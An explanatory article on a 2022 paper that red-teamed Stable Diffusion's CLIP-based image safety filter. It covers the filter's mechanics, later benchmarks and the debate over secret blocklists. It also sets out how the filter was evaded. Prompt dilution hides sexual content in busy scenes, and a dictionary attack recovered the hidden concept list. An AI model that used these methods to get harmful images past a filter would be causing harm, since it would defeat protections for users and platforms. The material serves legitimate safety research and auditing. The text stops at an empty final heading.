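# Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter: the 2022 critique and what followed

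## Stable Diffusion's release and how its safety filter worked

*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* is a 2022 paper by Javier Rando, Daniel Paleka, David Lindner and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It examines the safety filter released with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. The filter checks each finished image and replaces any it classes as unsafe with a black image. The authors found that it checked only for sexual content, not violence or gore, and that users could still get sexual images past it. They also found that they could recover most of its hidden list of blocked concepts with about a minute of computing. They argued that developers should publish and document such safeguards in full. They posted the paper on 3 October 2022, last revised it on 10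 November, and presented it as a poster at the machine-learning safety workshop of NeurIPS 2022, one of the field's main conferences.

### The release in August 2022

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Its developers added random noise to training images and taught a network to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from noise and removes it in small steps, guided by the user's text prompt.

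On 10 August 2022, Stability AI gave researchers access to Stable Diffusion. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credited Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich with leading the work, and reported that more than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day. The model needed less than 10 GB of memory on a consumer graphics card and took a few seconds per image, so people could run it at home. Copies leaked before the public release, and according to the news site ActuIA, users of the forum 4chan and others made nude images with them.

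The public release followed on 22 August. Developers added the filter to the code in the last three days before that date. The file containing the filter's weights appeared on 20 August in CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the repository from which users download the model.

Stability AI introduced the filter in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* as an "AI-based Safety Classifier", which the software package included by default. The post said that the classifier would remove outputs that "may not be desired by the model user", that its parameters could be "readily adjusted", and that the company welcomed suggestions for improving it. The post didn't list the kinds of content the classifier covered, so a reader could easily have taken it for a general safeguard that also covered violence. In the project's own instructions, a copy of which is hosted by Hugging Face, the developers described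 a narrower purpose for the "Safety Checker Module", which was to make explicit outputs less likely. "Safety Classifier", "safety checker" and the paper's "safety filter" all refer to the same component.

Stable Diffusion came with a licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which allowed commercial use and made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. Anyone who redistributed the model had to include the licence.

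People could use DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator of the same year, only through OpenAI. In *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), dated 20 July, the company invited a million people from a waiting list and sold them credits, each good for one prompt. It ran content filters on its own servers, used automated and human monitoring, and had removed the most explicit images from the training data. It dropped the waiting list in September, but people still had to sign up with OpenAI (*DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). Developers could not build DALL-E into their own products until 3 November, when OpenAI opened a public beta of its programming interface, and the model still ran on OpenAI's machines. Stable Diffusion's developers, by contrast, "released the whole thing", as the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022).

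OpenAI could refuse a request, and users could reach its model only through the company. Stability AI's filter ran on the user's own computer, where the model worked just as well without it, and ActuIA noted at the time that users could switch it off. The filter could not stop a determined person with a copy of the model, but it could spare users images they had not asked for and give companies building on Stable Diffusion a ready-made check. The phrase "may not be desired by the model user" fits that more modest purpose. The paper's complaint applies most strongly to companies that relied on the check, because they needed to know what it covered.

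Rando and colleagues, who were academics outside the company, could red-team the filter because its code was public and its stored numbers came with the download. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Vicki Boykis explains in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* that the term comes from cybersecurity, where an organisation authorises a red team to play the attacker, by technical break-ins or by deceiving staff, while a blue team defends. Boykis points out that DALL-E and Midjourney, another image generator, were offered through websites, where outsiders could not inspect the code.

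### How CLIP compares a picture with words

The filter uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, to determine what an image shows. The filter's makers did not train it on examples of safe and unsafe pictures or give it a list of forbidden shapes or colours.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, in a shared space where a picture lies near its description. Radford and colleagues (2021) trained the model on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to predict which caption goes with which image. *Cross the Gap* (2025), a later study of CLIP's geometry, describes how training on a batch of *N* captioned images increases the similarity of the *N* true pairs and decreases that of the *N*² − *N* false ones. A batch of four images, for example, has four true pairs and twelve false ones.

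"Similarity" means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. To compute it, one multiplies the two embeddings number by number, adds the products, and divides the sum by the length of each embedding, treated as an arrow in space. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 for arrows pointing in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles, and −1 for arrows pointing in opposite directions. The arrows' lengths don't affect the result because the division cancels them out.

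OpenAI's *CLIP*, which introduced the model, gives the example of sorting photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. The model scores how well "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" match each picture, and the higher score determines the label. This is close to the task on which CLIP trained. The safety filter instead compares the image's similarity to one unsafe concept with a fixed threshold, without checking whether a harmless description would fit better. CLIP's training does not supply this threshold, so somebody had to choose it.

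The makers set the filter's thresholds between 0.18 and 0.22, on a similarity scale that ends at 1. An image therefore counts as a match for an "unsafe" concept when its embedding is within roughly 77 to 80 degrees of the concept's. The thresholds are this low because CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions of the shared space, so even a picture and its perfect caption stay well apart. *Mind the Gap* (2022) named this separation the modality gap. *LAION-5B* (2022), which describes the collection of web images from which Stable Diffusion's training data came, used CLIP to remove captions that did not fit their pictures, with a threshold of 0.28 for English text. It used a different version of CLIP, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a threshold near 0.2 is clearly not a mistake. The filter's whole decision takes place within a narrow band of scores,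 where a difference of 0.01 is meaningful.

### From finished image to verdict

The filter goes through the same steps for every image:

1. Stable Diffusion finishes the picture. With *Merge branch 'add_safety_checker'*, the change that put the filter into the project's image-making script, Patrick Esser placed the check after this point and before the script saves anything. The filter receives the picture alone and never sees the prompt.
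2. A preparatory step adjusts the pixel values so that their average and spread resemble those of CLIP's training images. The image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of the model, then turns the picture into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. The filter computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and three stored text embeddings, the special care concepts. All three describe children, and each has its own threshold. A match with any of them makes the next step stricter.
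4. The filter computes the similarity between the image and 17 further stored text embeddings, the unsafe concepts, again with one threshold for each.
5. If the image exceeds the threshold for even one unsafe concept, the filter replaces it with a black image and logs a warning, which suggests trying another prompt or another seed (the number that sets the starting noise). Otherwise the picture goes through unchanged.

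Steps 3 to 5 come down to one inequality. Write *s(i)* for the similarity between the image and unsafe concept *i*, and *t(i)* for that concept's threshold. The filter blocks the image if, for any *i* from 1 to 17,

*s(i) − t(i) + a > 0*,

where *a* is 0.01 if the image matched a special care concept and 0 if it did not.

In a hypothetical case, an image has a similarity of 0.185 to an unsafe concept whose threshold is 0.19. If the image matches none of the three special care concepts, which describe children, the sum is 0.185 − 0.19 + 0 = −0.005, and the image passes. If it matches one of them, the sum is 0.185 − 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.005, and the filter blocks it. An image with a similarity of 0.175 to the same unsafe concept would pass either way. A special care match alone never blocks an image, so an ordinary picture of a child passes unless it is too similar to one of the 17 unsafe concepts.

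Of those 17 concepts, nine have a threshold of 0.19 and five have 0.21, while 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 each occur once. These values look like the product of trial and error, and the developers were open about setting them by hand. On 30 August, eight days after the release, they added a short description of the filter to the model card, the document that accompanies a published model. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert wrote that each concept had a "hand-engineered weight" and that the concepts were intentionally hidden. The description is imprecise. The "weight" is a threshold that the code subtracts, and what the description calls a "class probability" is a cosine similarity, not a probability.

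The filter compares each concept's score with its own threshold and does not add the scores together. An image that falls just short of all 17 thresholds passes, but even a slight excess over one threshold turns it black. Adding concepts to the list could therefore only make the filter block more. The code computes a score for every concept but returns only the images and a yes or no for each image, so the user cannot see which concept caused a block.

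### What the code does and what the paper's pseudocode has

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix most likely contains an error. It sets the adjustment to 0 when an image matches a special care concept and to 0.01 when it does not, which would make the filter more lenient with images that resemble children. In the original source code, which Hugging Face hosts in full and Boykis reproduces in relevant part, the adjustment starts at 0.0 and becomes 0.01 after a match. Rando and colleagues' main text agrees with the code, describing the special care concepts as triggering enhanced filtering.

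The term "cosine distance", which appears in both the code and the pseudocode, can also mislead readers. Cosine distance usually means 1 minus cosine similarity, as it does in *Cross the Gap*, so a large value means two things are unlike. But the function in the code returns the similarity itself. Anyone who took the name literally would conclude that the filter blocks the images least like its unsafe concepts.

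The code also rounds each result to three decimal places before comparing it with zero. An image that exceeds a threshold by less than 0.0005 passes as a result, though this will rarely matter.

Stability AI had assured users that they could readily adjust the filter's parameters, but a flaw in the code undermines one such adjustment. In a comment beside the line that sets the adjustment to 0.0, the programmers explained that a higher value makes the filter stronger but blocks more harmless images. If a cautious company chose 0.05, every threshold would in effect drop by 0.05, as intended. But when an image matches a special care concept, the code sets the adjustment to 0.01 instead of adding 0.01 to the existing value. The company's filter would then apply an adjustment of 0.05 to most images and only 0.01 to those that resemble children, which is the opposite of what the special care rule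 is for. The flaw has no effect at the default setting and appears only when someone raises the value above 0.01. A user who had read only the release post or the model card could not have foreseen it.

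## What the filter missed and what it wrongly blocked

Rando and colleagues tested the filter by generating images and noting which ones it turned black. It passed violent and disturbing images and some sexual ones, and it blocked some harmless ones. These tests were illustrations rather than a systematic evaluation, since they chose the prompts themselves, gave few counts, and did not try to cover every topic that people might consider offensive or dangerous. Other researchers have since measured the same filter on thousands of labelled images. They confirmed the main weaknesses but also found that the filter did fairly well on sexual content, the one subject it was built for.

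### Violence, gore and real people

The filter did not block gore, violence (including violence against children), or images of extreme suffering such as starvation. "Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter" recovered the hidden list of 17 unsafe concepts and found that all of them describe nudity or sexual content, so a picture of a killing matches none of them. The special care rule doesn't help, because for images of children it only makes the filter stricter about sexual content.

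Q16, another classifier built on CLIP, detects violent images moderately well, scoring 0.648 out of 1 in a later benchmark, *UnsafeBench*. The makers of Stable Diffusion's filter could also have used CLIP to detect violence, by adding embeddings for violent scenes and choosing thresholds for them, but the filter would then have blocked more harmless images.

Stable Diffusion also placed no limits on realistic images of real people. Rando and colleagues made pictures with it of public figures in absurd situations, which OpenAI prohibited on DALL-E at the time. Whether a filter should block such images is a harder policy question than whether it should block gore, because satire and deception can look the same in a picture.

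### Prompt dilution

Sexual images could get past the filter when they contained enough unrelated detail. Rando and colleagues called adding such detail to the prompt "prompt dilution." One prompt that placed nudity inside a larger street scene evaded the filter about half the time. Dilution doesn't require knowledge of the filter's hidden concepts, and it can happen by accident when a user asks for a busy scene. It matters most where a company runs the filter on its own servers and users cannot switch it off.

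The weakness exists because CLIP produces a single embedding for the whole picture. Everything visible influences that embedding, and the more unrelated things the picture contains, the further it moves from the embedding of a short phrase about nudity.

A toy calculation shows the geometry. It is an illustration and not the paper's. Suppose a picture containing only unsafe content has a similarity of 0.25 to an unsafe concept whose threshold is 0.19. The filter blocks it. Now add one unrelated object. Suppose the new embedding is an equal mix of two arrows of length 1, one for the unsafe part and one for the object, at right angles to each other, and that the object has a similarity of 0 to the concept. The two arrows add up to an arrow of length √2, or about 1.41. The new similarity is therefore

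*(0.25 + 0) / √2 ≈ 0.18*,

which is below 0.19. The picture passes, although the unsafe part is still there. With *n* unrelated parts of this kind, the similarity is 0.25/√(*n* + 1), which comes to 0.125 for three. To survive even one unrelated part, the original picture would have needed a similarity of about 0.27.

In practice, CLIP does not build an image's embedding by adding up its objects. Its image embeddings also cluster in one region of the space, so two unrelated pictures are not at right angles and the similarity may fall by less. But the filter's margins are so narrow that a small fall can be enough to get an image past it.

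Rando and colleagues suspected that the special care rule has the same weakness, since it relies on the same kind of comparison, but they did not test this.

### Harmless pictures turned black

The authors found false positives with a prompt for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. They ran it with 15 different seeds, and the filter blocked 8 of the images, none of them explicit. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked no images. Fifteen images are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be between about 27% and 79%, but the difference from the other subjects is unlikely to be due to chance.

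All the blocked images exceeded the threshold for the same concept, a general label for unsuitable content. CLIP places pictures of Trump near that label, and Rando and colleagues did not establish why. That association is enough to produce a black image, because the filter never checks whether a harmless description such as "a man in a swimsuit" would fit the picture better. Rando and colleagues considered this a fairness problem, because the filter more often blocks harmless pictures of people whom CLIP places near an unsafe concept.

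"Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter" also reports two abstract images, shared on Twitter by Hannu Töyrylä, that the filter matched with both a special care concept and sexual ones. Neither image shows a child or anything else recognisable.

### Later measurements of the same filter

Later studies score the filter with a few standard measures. Accuracy is the share of all images that a classifier judges correctly. Recall is the share of the unsafe images that it catches, and precision is the share of the images it blocks that really are unsafe. F1 combines precision and recall:

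*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*.

It is high only when both are high, and it ignores the harmless images that the classifier correctly lets through.

One early test used the Unsafe Diffusion dataset, which Yiting Qu and colleagues published in 2023. It has 800 images from four image generators, labelled by hand as safe or as sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful or political. *DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) reprints the published results for Stable Diffusion's filter: an accuracy of 0.75, a precision of 0.59, a recall of 0.52 and an F1 of 0.55. Because 580 of the images are safe, a filter that blocked nothing would have had an accuracy of about 0.73, only slightly lower. The recall means that the filter missed nearly half of the unsafe images.

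Even that recall is higher than expected, because only 48 of the 220 unsafe images are labeled "sexual". The filter must have caught a fair number of images from other categories, perhaps because they also contained some nudity.

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested the filter more fairly. They searched for 158 unsafe keywords to collect real images from LAION-5B and AI-generated ones from Lexica, an online gallery of images made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Three authors labelled the results by hand, which left about 10,000 usable images in 11 unsafe categories. They scored the filter only on sexual content because that is all it targets. Its F1 score was 0.833 on real images and 0.727 on AI-generated ones.

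Across both kinds of image, the filter scored 0.785, the best result on sexual content among the five conventional classifiers in the study. NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, scored 0.624. The filter therefore beat several classifiers trained on unsafe images, though it had no such training itself. Its lower score on AI-generated images is still a concern, because those are the only images it is meant to check. Qu and colleagues examined the images that this filter and two similar classifiers misjudged. Among the AI-generated ones, they repeatedly found nudity in an artistic style and grids of several small pictures. In the strongest of their attack tests, the filter misjudged every image it had previously judged correctly.

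Comparing this result with another team's shows the coverage gap. In *T2ISafety*, a benchmark presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, Li, Shi and colleagues ran the filter on the roughly 2,000 test images of UnsafeBench and counted all the unsafe categories. The filter's F1 fell to 0.320. Both results use images from the same collection, and most of the difference comes from what each team counted as unsafe.

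Li and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.358 on the Unsafe Diffusion dataset, well below the 0.55 in the original study. The difference may come from the selection of images, since the original study tested the filter only on the 40% of images not used to train its own classifier. For comparison, a detector that caught every sexual image and flagged nothing else would score about 0.36 on all 800 images.

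The filter also performs poorly on images from newer models. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) generated images with models including Stable Diffusion 3.5, using prompts meant to produce several kinds of unsafe content. Two people labelled a random sample of 400 images, and the researchers compared these labels with the results of three classifiers. Stable Diffusion's original filter agreed with the human labels on 59.0% of the images, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing. The classifier from the Unsafe Diffusion study agreed on 73.5%, and Moderation API, an online service, agreed on 89.2%.

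None of these tests says much about how often the filter disturbs people who are doing nothing wrong. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, measured exactly that. They took collections of pictures that they treated as harmless, so that every block counted as a false positive. The filter, which they call "CLIP-distance", blocked:

- 4.7% of 11,106 captioned photographs of people gathered automatically from the web;
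- 1.2% of 11,628 pictures of people from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes;
- 1.1% of 11,685 pictures without any people.

The web photographs came from the least selective collection, and some may have been borderline, so 4.7% may slightly overstate how often the filter wrongly blocked them. Within that collection, the filter blocked 5.5% of the pictures of women and 4.1% of the pictures of men. On MSCOCO, the two rates were nearly equal.

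The rate was highest for children under 15, at 9.1%, compared with 4.0% for adults between 30 and 64. Many of the blocked pictures showed babies in nappies or without clothes. Leu and colleagues call the cause unclear, but the special care rule, a deliberate precaution that their audit does not discuss, probably contributed.

Blocking the sausages and doughnuts is harder to defend. Leu and colleagues hid random parts of each wrongly blocked picture to see which parts had triggered the filter. Often it was the food, particularly the hole of the doughnut. Bananas also triggered it. Two other classifiers in the audit blocked none of the pictures that showed only food. The filter seems to react to rough similarities in shape.

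Leu and colleagues did not measure how many unsafe images the filter missed, because they lacked reliable collections of such images and had ethical reservations about downloading them. Their audit therefore covers only harmless images that were wrongly blocked, while the F1 scores combine both kinds of error in a way that depends heavily on the test set. Take a hypothetical filter that catches 80% of sexual images and wrongly blocks 4.7% of harmless ones. On a test set of 500 sexual and 500 harmless images, it blocks 400 correctly and about 24 wrongly, for an F1 of about 0.87. On a website where only 10 of every 1,000 images are sexual, the same filter blocks 8 correctly and about 47 wrongly, for an F1 of about 0.25. Benchmarks contain a much higher proportion of unsafe images than ordinary use does, so a filter with a good F1 score can still block more harmless images than unsafe ones in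 ordinary use.

### The repairs the authors proposed

Rando and colleagues suggested three ways to counter dilution, without building any of them.

A filter could cut each image into its components and check them separately. In the toy calculation, this would restore the unsafe part's similarity to 0.25. But each additional check adds another chance of a false positive. If a check wrongly fires 1.2% of the time and an image has ten parts, the image has about an 11% chance of being wrongly blocked, assuming the checks are independent. Cropping could also make a harmless object that resembles unsafe content, such as a sausage, more likely to be blocked, because the object would fill its frame.

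Developers could instead retrain CLIP so that explicit content weighs more in the embedding. The audit includes a related case. LAION, the organisation behind LAION-5B, trained a classifier on top of CLIP with about 242,000 images, without changing CLIP itself. This classifier blocked one of the 11,685 pictures without people, while Stable Diffusion's filter blocked 131. But LAION's classifier blocked 18.5% of the web photographs of women and 0.7% of those of men, a far worse imbalance than the untrained filter's. Training can therefore replace strange errors about food with worse ones about people, depending on the examples used.

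The remaining proposal was to check the user's prompt as well, as OpenAI did with DALL-E. El Khader and colleagues trained one such filter, DiffGuard, on about 250,000 prompts, 40% of them unsafe. They report an F1 score of 0.94 on the prompts of the Unsafe Diffusion dataset, although another table in the paper gives 0.92 for the same version. They compare this with 0.55 for Stable Diffusion's filter, but the two scores are not directly comparable because DiffGuard judged about 1,400 prompts and the older filter judged finished images.

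The result suggests that explicit wording is easy to catch. But a prompt filter does not check the generated image, and this is more of a problem with newer image generators. Leng and colleagues found that models combining language and image generation produced unsafe images from vague or figurative prompts that older diffusion models failed to interpret. A prompt check would work best alongside an image check.

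Segmenting the image or retraining CLIP would not make the filter block violence unless someone also decided that it should. DiffGuard covers violence because its developers included descriptions of violent scenes in the training data.

### Classifiers built on vision-language models

Much of the newer work replaces the fixed list of embeddings with a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. The operator describes the forbidden categories in words, and the model answers whether the picture falls under any of them. *UnsafeBench* found in 2024 that such models covered more categories than the conventional classifiers. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) used one, Qwen3-VL-8B, because the usual classifiers could not handle categories such as propaganda and self-harm. The researchers gave the model a list of ten categories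 and asked for a yes or no.

Li and colleagues compared several of these classifiers with Stable Diffusion's filter, counting every unsafe category. Their own classifier, ImageGuard, is a vision-language model further trained on hand-labelled images. SMID, one of the test sets, consists of real photographs that people rated as morally good or bad. The figures are F1 scores.

| Classifier | Unsafe Diffusion | SMID | UnsafeBench |
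|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.358 | 0.263 | 0.320 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.530 | 0.666 | 0.537 |
| PerspectiveVision | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.810 |
| GPT-4o | 0.625 | 0.521 | 0.555 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.489 | 0.644 | 0.534 |
| ImageGuard | 0.689 | 0.704 | 0.683 |

Every vision-language model in the table beats the old filter on every test set, as expected, since most of the unsafe images are of kinds the filter was never meant to catch. The table also shows how much better a classifier does on images like those it was trained on. PerspectiveVision, which Qu and colleagues trained on UnsafeBench images, scores 0.810 there and 0.500 on Unsafe Diffusion. Most of ImageGuard's improvement also came from its training images, which raised its F1 on its own test set from 0.551 to 0.840. Changes to the model's design added only another 0.02. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are general-purpose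 models that their makers have since replaced, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVision*, report higher figures for their own classifier, which was 92.0% accurate on one test set and 91.3% on another, 8.6 and 15.5 points ahead of GPT-4o. They built both test sets themselves, so some of the lead may disappear on other data, as PerspectiveVision's did. The classifier's adaptability may be more useful than its accuracy, because an operator can add a category by rewriting the instructions, without retraining the model. SafeVision takes about 0.3 seconds per image and is over 16 times faster than GPT-4o. However, Xu and colleagues found that small vision-language models without training like SafeVision's often do worse than traditional classifiers.

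Some of the remaining error comes from the labels. UnsafeBench's annotators had an agreement score of 0.47, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People disagree about what is hateful or disturbing, so a classifier trained on one team's labels will look worse when tested against another's. Classifiers also use different categories. *InGuard* (2026), which still lists Stable Diffusion's filter among the widely deployed ones, warns that anyone who needs to detect gore must either test a classifier on gore specifically or adapt the classifier.

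## Recovering the hidden list and the case against undocumented safeguards

In August 2022, Stable Diffusion's developers had published everything a user needed to run its safety filter, but not the words that defined what it blocked. A company could not look up whether the filter covered gore, for example. Rando and colleagues recovered nearly all of those words and used the result to argue that developers should not keep their safeguards secret.

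### What the developers published and what they held back

The public code on Hugging Face contains only placeholders for the concepts, rows of ones that the program overwrites with real values from the downloaded weights file. Every user therefore had the embeddings and thresholds of all 20 concepts, 17 unsafe and three "special care".

The developers withheld the short English phrases from which they had computed these embeddings. Nobody can tell what an embedding stands for by looking at its 768 numbers, so users could run the filter without knowing what it was checking for.

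The filter's developers had not documented which version of CLIP they used. Rando and colleagues needed to know because another version would turn the same phrase into different numbers. They found the answer in proposed code changes that the developers had not merged.

### The dictionary attack

Websites usually store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a fixed-length code that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to turn back into it. A thief who steals the hashes can't read the passwords, but can compute the hashes of many likely passwords and look for a match. This is called a dictionary attack, and it finds weak passwords no matter how good the hash function is.

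A CLIP text embedding resembles a hash in that the same text always gives the same numbers, the numbers are unreadable, and anyone with a copy of CLIP can check a guess. An attacker could never try every possible text, but the filter's makers were likely to have chosen short English phrases for things people want to block, and there aren't many of those. Security researchers would say the inputs had low entropy, meaning that a short list of guesses probably included them.

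Rando and colleagues put together a list of single words from five sources:

- the 10,000 most common English words;
- two published lists of offensive words;
- a list of body parts;
- the names of forums on Reddit with more than 50,000 users.

The researchers computed the embedding of every word and compared it with the stored embeddings. A cosine similarity of 1 meant they had found the original word. The computation took about a minute on one NVIDIA RTX A6000, a graphics processor that most cloud providers rented out for less than a dollar.

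Some entries were two-word phrases, which a list of single words could not match exactly. But CLIP places texts with related meanings close together, so a word from a hidden phrase still scores high. With a proper hash, an attacker would learn nothing from a near miss, because changing one letter changes the whole code. For each concept without an exact match, the researchers recorded the ten highest-scoring words and tried to guess the phrase from them. The minute of computing does not include this guesswork.

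Near misses greatly reduce the number of word pairs to test. Ten thousand words form 100 million ordered pairs, which would take about a week to test at 10,000 guesses a minute. The ten best words for one concept form only 100 pairs, which a person could read through.

The filter's makers could not have solved this by switching to a cryptographic hash, because the filter has to measure how close an image is to each concept, and hashing destroys that information. Any embedding that works in the filter also lets an attacker see when a guess is nearly right.

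Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 unsafe concepts and two of the three special care concepts exactly. Their guesses for the other three had similarities of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.94.

### Confirmation from LAION's list

After posting the paper, the researchers learned that the list had been online in plain text all along, in a settings file in a LAION code repository for a detector of sexual images. Stable Diffusion's developers had not linked to the file, and nothing in it indicated that their filter used these concepts. The file confirmed that the attack had worked and contained the three missing entries.

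Two of the three guesses were nearly right. The special care guess, with a similarity score of 0.94, used a synonym for one word, and the unsafe guess, at 0.95, had the right anatomical term but lacked an adjective. The third guess, at 0.93, named people in general, while the real entry named children. This error concerned the most serious kind of content such a filter can face, yet the guess scored only 0.01 below the one with the synonym. The researchers could not have identified the serious error from similarity scores alone.

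A near match is also a poor substitute for the original embedding. A similarity of 0.93 corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees. An image with a similarity of exactly 0.20 to the real concept lies about 78 degrees away from it, so it could in principle lie anywhere from about 57 to 100 degrees from the guess, a similarity between 0.55 and −0.17. Real images will rarely come close to these extremes, but a difference of 0.01 can change whether the filter blocks an image. This matters little to an attacker, who has the real embeddings in the weights file, but more to anyone trying to document the filter from the outside.

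LAION's file would also have been unreliable documentation. It lists five special care concepts, but the filter has three, and Rando and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### The argument against secrecy

The paper argues that hiding the list did not stop an attacker but kept developers from judging the filter, and that a hidden list could conceal censorship.

The attack is good evidence that secrecy did not stop an attacker. Hiding the list also had limited value, since prompt dilution works without knowing its contents and home users could switch the filter off.

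Rando and colleagues write that the lack of documentation had "prevented" developers from properly assessing the risks. This is right in substance but too strong, because a developer could have discovered that the filter ignored violence by generating a few violent images, as Rando and colleagues did. But developers had to learn by trial and error what could have been documented in one sentence, and those who assumed that a "safety" filter covered violence had no reason to test it. Somebody did ask about the original concepts on the software project's public page, and the project's developers did not point to LAION's file in reply.

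Publishing the list would not have told users why a particular image was blocked. Boykis, a programmer who had worked on content moderation, got a black image while trying to generate a picture of dolphins. Even after reading the paper, which prints the recovered list, Boykis could only guess that the picture had come too close to one of the sexual terms. To learn which one, a user needs the individual scores, which the filter computes and then discards. Rando and colleagues published a notebook, a small program that runs in a web browser, that lets users test any image and see which concepts it matches. This is more useful than the list to someone trying to fix a false positive.

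Secrecy also hampered independent researchers. In an audit of the filter for the 2024 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability, Leu and colleagues wrote that details of the 17 concepts "have not been revealed". The recovered list had by then been public for 20 months, but they did not cite the paper that published it. The list's anatomical terms and descriptions of children would have suggested why the filter blocked sausages and so many pictures of children.

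The claim about censorship describes a risk rather than anything the developers did, since every recovered concept concerns sexual content or children. But a user could not have distinguished an embedding of a political slogan from one of a sexual term, and a company could add a political one without changing any code. Something similar had already happened with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. NYU's *Banned* describes how Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at the university, found that Copilot contained a hashed list of 1,170 blocked words. Along with offensive terms, it included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". GitHub may only have wanted to avoid controversy, but users could not have known that these words were on the list until somebody decoded it.

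This claim is in some tension with the first one. If anyone can recover a hidden list in a minute, it can't conceal censorship for long. But the audit suggests that even specialists may not hear that somebody has recovered the list, so censorship could still go unnoticed. The worry is greater for filters that run on a company's own servers, where outsiders have no embeddings to attack. Rando and colleagues make the same complaint about OpenAI, which had described DALL-E's filter in general terms without listing the blocked concepts. They cite a Twitter post by Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, whose own product had a hidden list at the time, as evidence that OpenAI's secrecy had raised concerns about censorship.

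### Does Kerckhoffs's principle apply to a classifier?

"Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter" bases its case on a rule from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works. Only the key, a short secret that the users can change, has to stay hidden. Security by obscurity is the opposite approach, in which a system is safe only as long as nobody finds out how it works. Rando and colleagues state the principle more broadly, writing that a system's security should not depend on the secrecy of its components.

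Publishing how a cipher works does its users almost no harm. Experts can study the method and report weaknesses, while an enemy who reads the same documents still lacks the key. If the key leaks, the users replace it.

A strong cipher stays secure after its design is published because its key is still secret, but Stable Diffusion's filter has no key. It consists of a public procedure, 20 embeddings and 20 thresholds. Once someone has all of these, the filter's protection depends entirely on how accurately it classifies images, and it makes many mistakes. Anyone with a copy can look for images that it wrongly passes, so publishing a weak classifier like this one can make it easier to evade. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore does not show by itself that developers should publish their filters.

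Part of the principle still applies. Designers should assume that an opponent will learn how the system works, and should not count secrecy as protection when it is easy to break. This fits a publicly distributed filter. The embeddings had to be in the download for the filter to work, and a user could test images against them without knowing any of the words on the list. Hiding the words added almost no security, so the developers could have published them with little loss.

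The case against undocumented safeguards is weaker for a filter on a company's server. The company can keep the embeddings and thresholds secret, limit how many images each user tests, and close the accounts of people who keep probing. Secrecy can make the filter's errors slower and harder to find, though it can't make the filter accurate. Rando and colleagues apply their recommendations to closed models as well as open ones, but their experiment doesn't settle the question for closed models because they already had the embeddings and thresholds of the filter they attacked.

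### The developers' reasons for hiding the list

The developers gave two different reasons for hiding the concepts. One is in the description added to Stable Diffusion's model card, where natolambert wrote that they were "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". The text dates from 30 August, almost five weeks before the paper appeared, so the developers had deliberately chosen secrecy before anyone published an attack. The paper's statement that the filter was undocumented also needs qualifying, because although the filter's own repository had no model card in September, Stable Diffusion's card already explained briefly how the filter worked.

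Rando and colleagues shared their findings with the Stable Diffusion team and with the researchers who had integrated the model into Hugging Face's software. The developers said they had also kept the list hidden to minimise users' exposure to explicit content, and acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. Rando and colleagues replied that the concern about exposure was valid but that the downsides of secrecy outweighed it.

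The developers could have gone further and described what the filter covers without exposing users to explicit words. They could have written that it checks for nudity and sexual content, is stricter with images resembling children, and ignores violence. With that description, companies would have had most of the information they needed. The developers could have put the explicit words in a separate file behind a warning.

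A commenter suggested nearly this at the time, asking under the proposed model card text for "at least broad hints" of what the filter detected besides nudity. natolambert had proposed the text so that users would know how the filter worked. The commenter thought people might want to be sure that certain things would not be generated, or to know whether the filter was hiding too much. The question went to two Hugging Face staff members. Judging by their titles, the changes to the model that Hugging Face lists after 30 August, up to May 2023, concern licensing, code examples and a software warning. A user's copy of Hugging Face's card for the next version, *Stable Diffusion v1-5*, repeats the sentence about hidden concepts unchanged.

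The stated aim of secrecy was to prevent reverse engineering. A published list does help people evade a filter, because it shows them which subjects the filter ignores and which ideas their images need to avoid. On a website that runs the filter for its users, that could save them a good deal of trial and error. But keeping Stable Diffusion's list secret added only about a minute of computing and some guesswork, while doing lasting harm to every company that built on the model. A developer with a server-side filter could reasonably publish its categories and error rates while keeping the exact embeddings private. The paper does not consider this compromise, which would address most of its concern about developers and part of its concern about censorship.

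### What the authors recommended

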